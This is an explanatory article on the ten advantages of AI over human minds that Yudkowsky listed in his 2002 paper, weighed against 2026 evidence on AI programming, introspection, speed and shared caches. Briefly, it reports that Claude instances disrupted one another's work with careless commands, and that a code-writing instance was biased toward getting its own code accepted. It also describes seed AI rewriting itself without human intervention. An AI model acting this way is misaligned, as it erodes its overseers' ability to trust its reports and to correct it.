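# Yudkowsky's "Advantages of minds-in-general": the 2002 list of AI's advantages over human brains

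## The 2002 paper and what its list claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), LOGI for short, is a long paper about how human intelligence works and how engineers might build artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote it as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Section 3.1, "Advantages of minds-in-general", fills only a few pages and lists ten ways in which a mind that did not come from natural selection could outdo a human one, among them faster thinking, extra hardware and the ability to improve its own design. Yudkowsky used the list to support his argument that an AI that reached roughly human ability would probably go on to surpass it.

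### Publication

Yudkowsky had been interested in the subject for some years. In September 1998 he posted the contents page of a half-finished web document, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), with sections headed "Seed AIs" and "The AI Advantage". He announced the draft of LOGI on 7 April 2002 on two mailing lists, including SL4, a forum for people interested in the far consequences of technology. He had not yet linked to it from the institute's main site, and he preferred to add nothing more until he had some idea of how readers would react.

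Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience, replied the next day. In *RE: PAPER* (Houston, 2002), he questioned several statements about the brain, including Yudkowsky's figure of about 200 signals a second for the limiting speed of neurons, on which part of the list depends. Houston thought that was probably the median, and knew of neurons with upper limits around 1,000.

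Two weeks later Yudkowsky (2002) announced the draft again in *PAPER*, a post to the Extropians list, which had a wider readership. In a short notice for the Foresight Institute's site, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he called the paper the institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence. He mentioned self-improving AI only in the last sentence and did not mention the advantages.

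The book that was to contain the paper, with the working title "Real AI", took another five years. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) published it with Springer as *Artificial General Intelligence*, a phrase from the old subtitle. In the preface, they offered the phrase as a name for a field that had none. They also reported that the field's members disagreed widely on timing. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard were five to ten years, and the most pessimistic ran to centuries.

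### Seed AI and minds-in-general

LOGI has three parts. In Part I, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is a system of many specialised, interdependent components, and that AI researchers had gone wrong by looking for a single principle behind it. Part II, the bulk of the paper, is his theory of those components. He arranges them in five levels, each built on the one below: code (or neurons, in a human), sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. In Part III, he supposes that somebody has had some success in building a general intelligence this way, and asks what might happen next. The ten advantages are in this part, so they assume a working AI already exists and don't explain how to build the first one.

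The AI he has in mind there is a *seed AI*, which he defines as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, claimed the term as his own and described how such an AI was meant to develop. It would rewrite its own source code to become more intelligent, use the new intelligence to rewrite itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build better hardware through nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, added that such a system would be "initially dumber than human" and set 2010 as the target date for developing it, with 2005 preferable.

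By 2002 Yudkowsky was more guarded. In LOGI he warns that seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because a system needs some intelligence before it can usefully improve itself. He also expects human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages. Some later definitions omit this early reliance on programmers. *Seed AI* (2021), on the LessWrong wiki, describes a system that rewrites its code "without human intervention".

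*Minds-in-general* means all possible minds, with human minds as one special case. Yudkowsky compares this change in viewpoint to the Copernican revolution, which showed that the Earth is one planet among several. He admits that no theory of minds-in-general exists yet, because humans are the only example and one example is too few to generalize from. But he thinks people can know that humans are unrepresentative without knowing what other minds look like. Natural selection produced the human brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful immediately. The result runs on slow neurons and is adapted to hunter-gatherer life. An engineer can plan several changes together and choose other materials.

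### The hedge

Yudkowsky opens Section 3.1 by defending the list. AI had a record of failed promises, and he expects readers to find it audacious to list the advantages of AIs before any exist. He asks these readers to take the list as a comparison between humans and minds in general, a narrower claim that he still qualifies with "probably". They may consider separately whether a given approach to AI can achieve one of the advantages, or whether anybody can do it "in less than fifty years".

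This makes the list hard to refute and, for the same reason, weak as a forecast. To refute an item, a critic would have to show that no possible mind could have that advantage, which looks nearly hopeless for something like faster sequential processing. But predicting what AI systems will do in a particular decade also requires assuming that people can build a design that has the advantage, a premise Yudkowsky set aside.

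Yudkowsky's later *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of these minds has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He concluded that people should resist generalising about "AIs" at all, since two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia. By this reasoning, the ten advantages are plausible if they mean "some possible mind has this" but doubtful if they mean "AIs have this". The wording in LOGI, where "minds-in-general may be able to" do one thing or another, allows both readings.

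### Human strengths and program strengths

Before giving the ten advantages of AIs, Yudkowsky lists the advantages of humans. He regards one as definite, at least over the AIs of the day: humans are flexible, generally intelligent organisms with a huge store of evolved complexity, years of experience of the world and about 10¹⁴ synapses working in parallel. He regards four more as probable, even over AIs on hardware that was then foreseeable.

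- **Raw computing power.** He counts each signal at a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation. At 200 signals a second, 10¹⁴ synapses would perform some 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, far more than any computer of 2002. The largest supercomputers have since passed that figure, so on his own way of counting this entry has lapsed.
- **Built-in abilities of neural tissue.** Neurons support pattern recognition and pattern completion directly, and he thought it could be enormously expensive for a computer to simulate this everywhere that the brain has it.
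- **Design effort.** Evolution has worked on the simpler, lower levels of the brain for so long that a programming team of reasonable size could probably not match the total.
- **A track record.** Humans have a long history as intelligent beings. He calls them "proven software".

The third of these entries applies only to lower levels, and this restriction matters because most of the ten advantages lie at higher levels, where Yudkowsky expects weaker design. By his figures, modern *Homo sapiens* is only 50,000 to 100,000 years old. He considers that long enough for selection to adjust existing tendencies but hardly long enough for it to build complicated new machinery. Deliberate reasoning is thus a recent addition to a brain that mostly evolved without it. At the lower levels, he expects a superb collection of small optimisations.

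He then lists four advantages that ordinary computer programs already had. They do repetitive work without boredom. They complete long, complex tasks without the errors people make when distracted or when short-term memory overflows. Their hardware performs long sequences of simple steps much faster than neurons can. Humans can also apply general intelligence to configuring every part of a program, whereas natural selection shaped the brain without intelligence. Yudkowsky says these advantages reinforce one another. His example, later in the paper, is the optimising compiler, which translates code into efficient machine instructions. It has no insight into what the code is for, but it does better than most human effort at the level of machine instructions because it is fast and can keep making tiny improvements without fatigue.

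Yudkowsky warns that none of this need carry over to a real AI, which "is not a computer program any more than a human is a cell". A person can get bored even though individual neurons don't, and a mind made of software might likewise be slow, distractible or opaque even though the underlying software is none of these things. Early large language models gave a small example of this when they got long multiplications wrong despite running on chips that can multiply exactly.

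So every program advantage needs a new argument before it can count as an advantage of minds. Serial speed has one, and it has its own entry among the ten. Boredom reappears as an example of an evolved trait that a self-modifying mind could turn down. Distraction and short-term memory do not reappear, which is a little surprising, since they are among the most familiar limits on human thought.

### The ten advantages

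These are the ten, in LOGI's order and under its names:

1. *New sensory modalities*: senses that humans lack, above all one for program code.
2. *Blending-over of deliberative and automatic processes*: mixing careful thought with fast routine computation.
3. *Better support for introspective perception and manipulation*: observing and adjusting one's own mental processes.
4. *The ability to add and absorb new hardware*: growing by acquiring more computing power.
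5. *Agglomerativity*: sharing thoughts, memories and skills directly with other AIs.
6. *Hardware that has different, but still powerful, advantages*: exact calculation and complete records of what a program did, for instance.
7. *Massive serialism*: running simple steps one after another far faster than neurons can.
8. *Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations*: doing without evolved traits that now work against people's professed goals.
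9. *Everything evolution just didn't think of*: a catch-all for designs that natural selection could not reach.
10. *Recursive self-enhancement*: improvements that make further improvements easier to find.

LOGI's list does not include copying a whole mind. Readers who know later discussions of AI may remember it as included, because software is easy to copy and the advantage seems obvious. Two items come close. The sixth mentions "lossless serialization", which means writing out the state of a program so that nothing is lost, and the fifth covers the transfer of memories and skills between AIs. Neither mentions making many copies of one trained mind. Yudkowsky even suggests under the fifth item that a project might never choose to divide its hardware among more than one AI.

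The text dated 2002 and the version printed in the 2007 book list the same ten advantages in the same order, with only trivial changes of wording. The opening hedge changed more. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that the human mind has "surprising flaws to match its surprising strengths". In the book he calls it "an astonishingly flimsy piece of work", and he now addresses the programmers and the evolutionary psychologists in his audience separately. Anyone citing the list from the book is therefore citing Yudkowsky's views of 2002.

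### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky no longer fully held those views by the time the book came out. On his website, he describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". In a note beside the link to LOGI, he says he no longer considers its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though it "still stands as a decent hypothesis" about how human general intelligence evolved. The note gives late 2006 as the expected publication date, so he wrote it before publication.

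In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that after the draft went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that its picture of AI looked very much like its picture of human intelligence. Yudkowsky had called the human mind a product of blind tinkering, yet had proposed the same levels of organisation for a machine. He replied at the time that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers, because they could not understand something so foreign while building it. Looking back, he calls this an excuse. People who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers, when understanding it would let them build one in many shapes.

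Yudkowsky broke from the human model because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot depended on a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to occur without any thinking or evolution. Until then he had worked with two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. The third example led him to ask what all of them had in common, and he arrived at the idea of an *optimization process*, meaning any process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". This idea describes a mind by its effects on the world, whereas LOGI describes one by its internal parts, which it takes from the human case.

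The essay is about the theory of mind design and does not go through the ten advantages, though "everything dated 2002 or earlier" literally includes them. But Yudkowsky stands by the contrast between natural selection and foresighted design, which he still calls "a reasonably shattering insight", and several of the advantages follow from that contrast without relying on the five levels. His change of mind therefore affects some items more than others. The speed of a computer chip does not depend on the theory. The third item, on introspection, however, involves inspecting "concept kernels", the patterns that LOGI places at the core of each learned category. If minds need not contain such patterns, there may be nothing for that part of the item to describe.

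## Reading code, introspection and freedom from evolved limits

Half of the ten advantages concern what a mind can perceive, what it can observe and change in itself, and which parts of the human design it can do without. They have little to do with speed or size. In describing one of them, new sensory modalities, Yudkowsky made a prediction about programming that can now be compared with what happened.

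### A sense for code

In LOGI, a *sensory modality* is a stack of feature detectors, each working on the output of the one below. A mind can also run much of the stack in reverse to form mental images. Humans have an elaborate modality for vision but none for computer programs. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to put a picture together one pixel at a time. He thinks this lack is why software is so fragile. An AI could have a *codic modality*, a built-in sense for code. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) had already proposed a "codic cortex" that would let an AI perceive machine instructions directly, both while writing them and while they ran.

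Yudkowsky uses colour vision to work out what such a sense should detect. A white object reflects mostly red light at sunset and more blue light in the shade, yet it looks white in both. Following the psychologist Roger Shepard, he explains that natural lighting varies in only three independent ways, so the eye needs exactly three colour channels to correct for it. Three channels are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, which vary in five to seven ways. He concludes that a sense is mainly for recognising the same thing when conditions change.

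Yudkowsky's example for code is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the nth number by calling itself twice, using the rule F(n) = F(n−1) + F(n−2). An iterative program starts from the beginning of the sequence and keeps the latest two numbers, adding them to get the next. The two programs look different as text, but a codic modality would show them as one algorithm in two orientations, much as people see the same chess pawn whether it is upright or tilted.

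The example also shows why this is difficult, since a programmer who cares about speed would not want the two programs to look the same. The simple recursive program repeats the same sums so often that its running time grows exponentially, while the iterative one needs only about n additions. *Sensory modality for code*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares the problem to a vision system that turns camera images into the positions of robots and discards their texture. A sense for code would also have to discard most details, and which ones are safe to discard depends on the task.

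An AI's ability to understand code also has a mathematical limit, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Yudkowsky doesn't require an AI to do this. Human vision works on ordinary scenes but fails on random pixels, and he thinks a sense for code, which he calls a "codic modality", would probably be badly designed if it handled all possible programs equally well. Even so, he ranked code as the hardest of three senses he suggested for an early AI, harder than billiard balls and the board game Go.

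Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with this sense "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" before beating people at programming. Kaj Sotala discussed the codic cortex in a 2012 paper on the advantages of digital minds.

### The Foresight objection

*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a post on the Foresight Institute's blog, called the idea appealing but wrong. The post has no byline, but J. Storrs Hall almost certainly wrote it. It probably dates from late 2009, because it appears between a post quoting a newspaper column of 7 November 2009 and an obituary of Ray Solomonoff, who died that 7 December. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010, and the author of another post nearby refers to Hall's book *Beyond AI* as his own.

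Hall's main argument is that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need full general intelligence to do it. He grants that computers are much faster than people at the detailed bookkeeping in programming. But the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject, and he sees no reason to expect the same advantage there. A specialised organ for code would therefore not put an AI's programming far ahead of its other abilities.

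He supports this with the history of *automatic programming*, a branch of AI that tried to turn ordinary specifications into working code and died out in the 1980s. According to one account he quotes, it failed because it required understanding English, which nobody could achieve without solving general AI. Hall adds that human programmers already improve exponentially by inventing better languages and algorithms. He had seen no argument that rearranging a mind's lower levels would work better than learning new ideas.

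### Programming by AI in 2026

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a useful test. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, was written in 535,496 lines of the language Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. He did it in 11 days using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

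Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to map patterns in one language onto the other. He then ran loops in which one instance of Claude translated a file, two more looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral witness. But Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found the unreleased version of Bun inside it, along with the names of 563 Rust files. This confirms that Anthropic had put the new code into use, though it doesn't show how good the code is.

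A port is easier than a new program in one important way, because the design already exists. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same architecture, and about a million automatic checks showed where behaviour had changed. Much of this is the bookkeeping that Hall conceded to computers, but not all of it. Claude had to trace how long each field of each data structure stayed in use, because Zig leaves this to programmers. In one case, a reviewing instance caught new code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a piece of memory before another library had finished with it.

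So the outcome Yudkowsky predicted has arrived, at least for large, well-specified jobs. The ability was uneven, though. Within about two minutes of the start of the same project's full run, several instances of Claude were disrupting one another's work with careless version-control commands, and Sumner had to have the instructions changed.

Claude's ability to program doesn't come from the cause Yudkowsky proposed, because nobody gave Claude a sense for code. Language models learn programming largely by predicting text, and code reaches them as a sequence of symbols, just as English does. This is closer to Hall's picture, in which a machine has to understand English before it can program well. But Hall also expected that people would have to work out how programming works before they could build such a machine, and Yudkowsky expected them to master the design of sensory modalities first.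 Engineers instead trained networks on a huge number of examples, and the networks learned to program without anyone having done either.

Training might have built something like a codic modality inside these networks. Researchers could look for one by checking whether the two Fibonacci programs produce similar internal activity, while a program that only looks like one of them produces different activity. If they found one, Yudkowsky would have been right that a good programmer needs such a modality, but the AI would have acquired it through training rather than in the way he expected.

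### Looking inward

The third advantage on the list is better support for introspection. People can introspect on their thoughts but not on individual neurons, and they can't watch their attention being allocated or a skill getting stronger. As Yudkowsky puts it, you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus encoding the memory. A mind with better access could notice these processes, form beliefs about them and deliberately change them.

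Elsewhere in LOGI he illustrates these steps with an imaginary AI named Aisa. Aisa notices that it is using a rule of thumb, and learns to predict when it will use the rule and what the result will be. Eventually it shifts computing power towards the processes that have produced useful thoughts.

It is hard to test whether a language model can do even the first of these, because it can imitate the many people in its training text who describe their inner lives. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works, while it read text in capital letters. He subtracted the activations for a comparison text to get a pattern representing "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation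 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right layer and strength. In his examples, the model reported something unusual before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up other details they give about the experience.

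Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model may also fail to report what it has detected. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model's answers denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers carried clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model was less good at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, compared with about 3.17 for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts.

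Success also depends heavily on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests on 500 concepts, with detection and correct naming scored separately. The detection rate was at least 32% for 242 of them. A linear formula using only the injected pattern accounted for 44.4% of the variation in detection, so much of the difference comes from the patterns themselves.

All these results concern a model's reports about its temporary activity. Reading its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and usefully editing them would be different abilities, and none of the three experiments tests either. Lindsey did find that models have modest control over their activations. When he told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for aquariums grew stronger. But this changes only the temporary activity and leaves the model's design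 as it was.

The experiments also don't show that models introspect better than people. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the methods they use for calculation, which is the kind of blindness Yudkowsky attributed to humans. So far, this part of the advantage belongs mostly to the people who study models, because software gives them much better access from outside. They can record a model's activations and insert a chosen concept at a chosen layer, which no neuroscientist can do with a person's thoughts.

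### Deliberate and automatic thought

Human thinking combines slow, deliberate reasoning with fast processes that people can't direct, such as recognising a face. Yudkowsky expected other minds to mix the two more freely. They might run simple reasoning in a stripped-down, faster form, or think deliberately about tasks that are automatic in humans, such as forming a new category. They might also write new programs and make them part of their own thinking. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search routines that feed his intuitive perception of the board.

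The 1998 version of the example describes a looser and a closer form of this. In the looser form, Kasparov wonders how to get a queen to some square and blanks out for a fraction of a second while a machine examines a million moves. In the closer form, his perception of each position already includes the search results, and the promising continuations stand out to him.

Models that write and run programs while they reason have reached the looser degree. A model that needs an exact sum can write a few lines of code, run them and read the answer, but the answer comes back as text, much as it would for a person at a keyboard. Sumner's port mixed the two kinds of process more thoroughly. Claude wrote the loops that organised the work, and they ran automatically, calling further instances of Claude wherever a step needed judgement. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude edit the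 loop, which then redid the faulty output.

The closer degree of integration exists in narrow systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains its neural network to predict the results of its own search, so that the network's initial evaluation of a position comes to include what the search would have found. Yudkowsky imagined a general mind that could do this at will, with a routine it had just written. Calling a program in the middle of a thought is a gain in convenience and speed, but it falls well short of what he imagined.

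### Evolved motives and learned habits

The eighth advantage would remove *misoptimizations*, which are evolved traits that have become outdated. A typical example is the taste for sugar and fat, which was useful when food was scarce. Yudkowsky says that if people could modify their own source code, they would eat "Hershey's lettuce bars", enjoy the treadmill and turn down their boredom when doing their taxes.

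Hall doubted the last of these. His Foresight post opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of code a day until he learned about loops, which let a computer repeat an instruction that is written only once. Hall argues that boredom prompts an intelligent mind to build a machine for repetitive work or to form a habit, and that almost any such mind would have it. This is a fair objection to removing boredom altogether, but Yudkowsky asked only for a way to adjust it, and a mind could still turn boredom up when a task needed a better method.

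Jacob Cannell raises a broader objection in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He doubts that human biases are as severe as Yudkowsky and his colleagues believe, and points out that these biases didn't stop good programmers from quickly getting the most out of each new generation of hardware. In any case, he says, "humans in produces humans out", meaning that AI inherits whatever biases people have because it learns from their writing.

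He is writing about errors of reasoning, which are not quite what LOGI means by misoptimizations. A language model has no body and did not evolve under food scarcity, so it has no evolved appetite for sugar. It can still pick up human habits from text, and training can add others. Sumner reports that an instance of Claude that had written some code was biased towards getting it accepted, as human authors often are. He therefore had separate instances review the code, showing them only the changes and telling them to assume the changes were wrong. This is one engineer's observation, and he did not measure the size of the effect.

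When Lindsey told models *not* to think about a word, its pattern in their activations was weaker than when he told them to think about it, but it stayed above the baseline. People have similar trouble keeping a forbidden thought out of mind. The likeness may be superficial, since an instruction that mentions a word could activate its pattern in almost any system that reads it.

The same experiments include a rough version of Yudkowsky's volume control. Some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Developers can therefore weaken an unwanted trait through further training, more directly than anyone can weaken a human appetite. But they make the change from outside the model, and they have to notice the trait first. A mind without evolved limits can still have unwanted traits from its training.

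### What evolution could not reach

The ninth advantage, "everything evolution just didn't think of", rests on the rule that natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at once. LOGI illustrates this with an imaginary eye that needs five separate genes. If each gene were present in 20% of the population, the chance of being born with all five would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Complete eyes would hardly ever occur for selection to favour, so selection has to make one part common before another part can depend on it.

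Yudkowsky uses the genetic code as an example of what evolution misses. Its 64 codons, which are three-letter sequences of DNA, specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several are redundant and one could in principle be reassigned to a new amino acid. But every gene in the organism that already uses that codon would have to change at the same moment, which only a designer could arrange. The code is a little less rigid than this suggests. Human cells read one stop codon as a 21st amino acid, selenocysteine, in a small number of proteins where an extra signal marks the exception. Evolution added this special case without changing the rest of the code.

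Cannell thinks evolution is a much better designer than this argument implies. It has explored circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and has found similar solutions in distant lineages. AI researchers arrived at neural networks too, which he takes as a sign that no dramatically better design remains to be found. He also argues that the vertebrate retina, often called a blunder because it is built back to front, is at least as good as the alternative.

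Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree less about the retina than it may seem. Like Cannell, Yudkowsky expects old, low-level machinery to be well made, and he looks for flaws mainly in deliberate reasoning. Convergence between lineages doesn't settle their remaining disagreement, because every lineage had to evolve through steps that were each useful. The success of neural networks in engineering is better evidence for Cannell, because engineers don't have that constraint. But they borrowed the idea from the brain, so they didn't arrive at it independently.

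Current AI also makes less use of foresight than LOGI assumed. Engineers plan a network's overall structure and its training, but they leave most of the internal detail to the training process, which adjusts the weights through a long series of small changes, each chosen because it reduces the error at that point. This process is far more directed than random mutation, but like evolution, it does not plan several steps ahead.

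The item is almost impossible to test because it is a catch-all. Any successful design that evolution missed would support it, but a failed one would count only against that design. The argument from incremental paths makes it likely that better designs exist, but it doesn't show what they are or how much better they would be. That would take a specific proposal, and the codic modality is the most specific one in LOGI.

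## Serial speed, added hardware, shared thoughts and copying

Four more of the ten advantages come from running on a computer. Computers take steps faster than neurons, can be expanded with more hardware, can exchange their contents directly, and store and calculate exactly. Copying is also an advantage of running on a computer, although it entered the discussion separately.

### Massive serialism

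Yudkowsky compares a neuron, which can fire about 200 times a second, with a 2002 processor, which could take about 2 billion steps a second, or ten million times as many. Anything a person does in under a second has to fit into fewer than 200 steps in a row. He thinks the brain does so much in parallel because nothing else would work in so few steps.

But the ratio compares the speed of single steps, not the speed of thought. In one step, a brain can send signals across all of its 10¹⁴ synapses, while a simple processor performs one operation. By Yudkowsky's count, a second of brain activity takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor performing 2 billion operations a second would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to do the same work. A single processor that imitated a brain synapse by synapse would therefore think ten million times more slowly than a person.

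Yudkowsky expected that an AI might have to "burn" serial speed to imitate parallelism, and he predicted a speedup of orders of magnitude only for simple, routine deliberation. The AI's full intelligence might also run faster than a human's, but only with enough hardware or good enough optimisation.

He also suggested redesigning some mental processes to suit fast serial chips. A brain might find a relevant memory by comparing the present situation with every stored memory at once. A program could instead compute a short code for each memory, giving similar memories the same code, and then search only the group whose code matches the present situation. Computing the code might take a long chain of steps, which neurons are too slow to finish in time. Such an AI could miss associations that people find obvious, and might have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

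Houston's figure of 1,000 signals a second for some neurons reduces the ratio only to two million. His other objections matter more. He thought chemical processes inside each cell might represent as much information as its firing does, in which case counting only the firing would understate the work a computer would have to imitate. Dozens of interacting molecular signals can change how a neuron behaves within seconds, and changes in gene expression follow within minutes. He also rejected Yudkowsky's view that the overall flow of thought is serial. Cognition looked parallel to him at every level, with only a few bottlenecks such as speech.

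### Amdahl's law

Yudkowsky expected the serial speed of chips to keep growing exponentially, but clock speeds levelled off at a few billion steps a second in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers turned to putting more processors side by side, which helps less. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains the limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, then n processors speed up the whole task by

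1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

For a task that is 95% parallel, 1,000 processors give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. Adding more processors barely helps, because the remaining 5% has to run in order. Making each step faster would speed up every part of the task equally.

Sotala also gives the usual reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people tend to use extra processors on larger problems, and that the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might work like a larger working memory for a mind. The mind wouldn't decide any faster, but it could take more into account.

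### How fast current models think

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the layers have to run in order. The model then writes one token, a word or part of a word, and starts again. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, can need a chain of at most 11,662 simple operations for one token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for one of the newer Gemma 4 models. Any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through tokens the model has already written, so its speed depends on how quickly the model writes.

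OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. That puts the standard speed at roughly 50. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, 23 times the median provider's speed.

At 50 tokens a second, a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would take at most about 580,000 sequential steps each second. This is roughly 3,000 times the 200 steps a neuron takes, but a neuron does more in each step. By Yudkowsky's figures, a neuron has about 1,000 synapses, and adding 1,000 inputs in pairs takes ten rounds. If weighting the inputs and firing each add one more step, one firing equals 12 of the model's steps, and the model's advantage falls to about 240 times. This rough estimate, which leaves out Houston's chemistry,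 is far below ten million.

Writing speed is simpler to compare. At the standard 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 40 words a second, while people speak two or three. The model is therefore about 15 times as fast as a person talking, and the service that runs at 750 tokens a second is more than 200 times as fast. These figures don't measure how much thought goes into each word.

A chip loses most of its speed waiting for data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit from the fact that the hardware has to read all of a model's weights from memory to produce each token for a single user. It can't produce more tokens a second than its memory bandwidth divided by the model's size. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second can run a 4-gigabyte model at about 19 tokens a second. *LIMINAL* (2025) puts the limit for Llama-405B, a much larger model,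 at about 750 tokens a second per user on the best memory of the time, and concludes that reaching 10,000 would take new algorithms.

Operators can spread a model over many chips to add bandwidth, but then the chips have to wait for one another. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), these delays are the main bottleneck when the text is short, and doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by about 20% or less.

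Yudkowsky had noticed both problems. He wrote that memory bandwidth increasingly limited computers. He also used a measure from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of computing, that counts the clock ticks a signal needs to cross a system. The count is about one in a brain, because a fast nerve fibre carries a signal 75 centimetres in one two-hundredth of a second, and far higher in a cluster of computers. Houston thought the brain's figure was at least five, since signals pass through several neurons, but that is still well below a cluster's.

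AI engineers mostly didn't redesign thought for serial chips. Modern models compare each new token with the earlier tokens in parallel, much like the brute-force memory search that Yudkowsky called a challenge "worthy of Hercules". Engineers also use parallel computation to increase serial speed. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. *Inference economics of language models* estimates that this can halve the time per token.

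### Adding hardware

A human brain has a maximum size and loses neurons with age, whereas a computer's owner can buy more hardware. Yudkowsky compares hardware growth with human evolution. Over the 5 million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain size tripled relative to body size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, also doubled relative to the size expected in a primate brain that large. Together these make a sixfold increase, or about 2.58 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, Moore's law produces the same increase in 3.9 years.

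The arithmetic is right, but it compares brain tissue with computing power per dollar. Evolution was also changing the brain's organisation as well as its size, and a program with six times the computing power is not necessarily six times as capable. Yudkowsky grants that intelligence is "more software than hardware" but still finds the comparison impressive.

AI developers have since increased their computing power faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes 13 to 16 months. Much of the growth came from larger budgets, which Yudkowsky had anticipated. He thought a project with an important result might attract enough money to give its AI hundreds of times more computing power.

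His prediction is less accurate in saying that an AI could "absorb" added hardware. A trained model has a fixed number of weights. With more chips it can reason for longer or serve more people, but developers who want a larger model usually have to train a new one, so most of the growth has come from new models.

The related item on different hardware includes lossless storage, which developers use whenever they save a model partway through training and later return to exactly that state.

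### One big human

Agglomerativity, the direct sharing of thoughts and skills between AIs, would make it harder to distinguish a group from an individual. Yudkowsky argues that people cooperate on hard problems only because they can't build "one big human". He says one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, much larger than the advantage six humans have over one. If a project can put all its hardware into one mind, it may have no reason to make several.

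Brain size can't explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, because their brains also work differently and humans learn most of what they know from other people. The comparison also leaves out that groups contain specialists and people who check one another's work. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that a large AI could simulate different points of view by running several lines of thought at once. Sotala adds that human organisations can gain parallel power by recruiting people but can't gain serial speed, and that small groups within them often pursue their own interests.

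Yudkowsky expected AIs to share thoughts in the form in which they think them. The closest equivalent in a language model is the *key-value cache*, a set of numbers that the model stores as it reads and uses as it writes. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need some translation between them. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS, in which one agent passes its whole cache to another that runs the same kind of model. The second agent then continues as if it had read what the first one read. On tests of mathematics, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was consistently more accurate than agents that exchanged text, and it needed no extra training.

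Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, tested what such an exchange can carry. They gave one copy of a small Qwen model a passage containing the answer to a question, and gave another the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy scored 18% on its own, against 66.5% when it could read the full passage. Overwriting entries in its cache didn't help. Even when they used the closest match among 6,000 entries the same model had produced elsewhere, the second copy got every question wrong. The cache is this sensitive because a model weighs its entries against one another, and a small change can give the wrong one the most weight.

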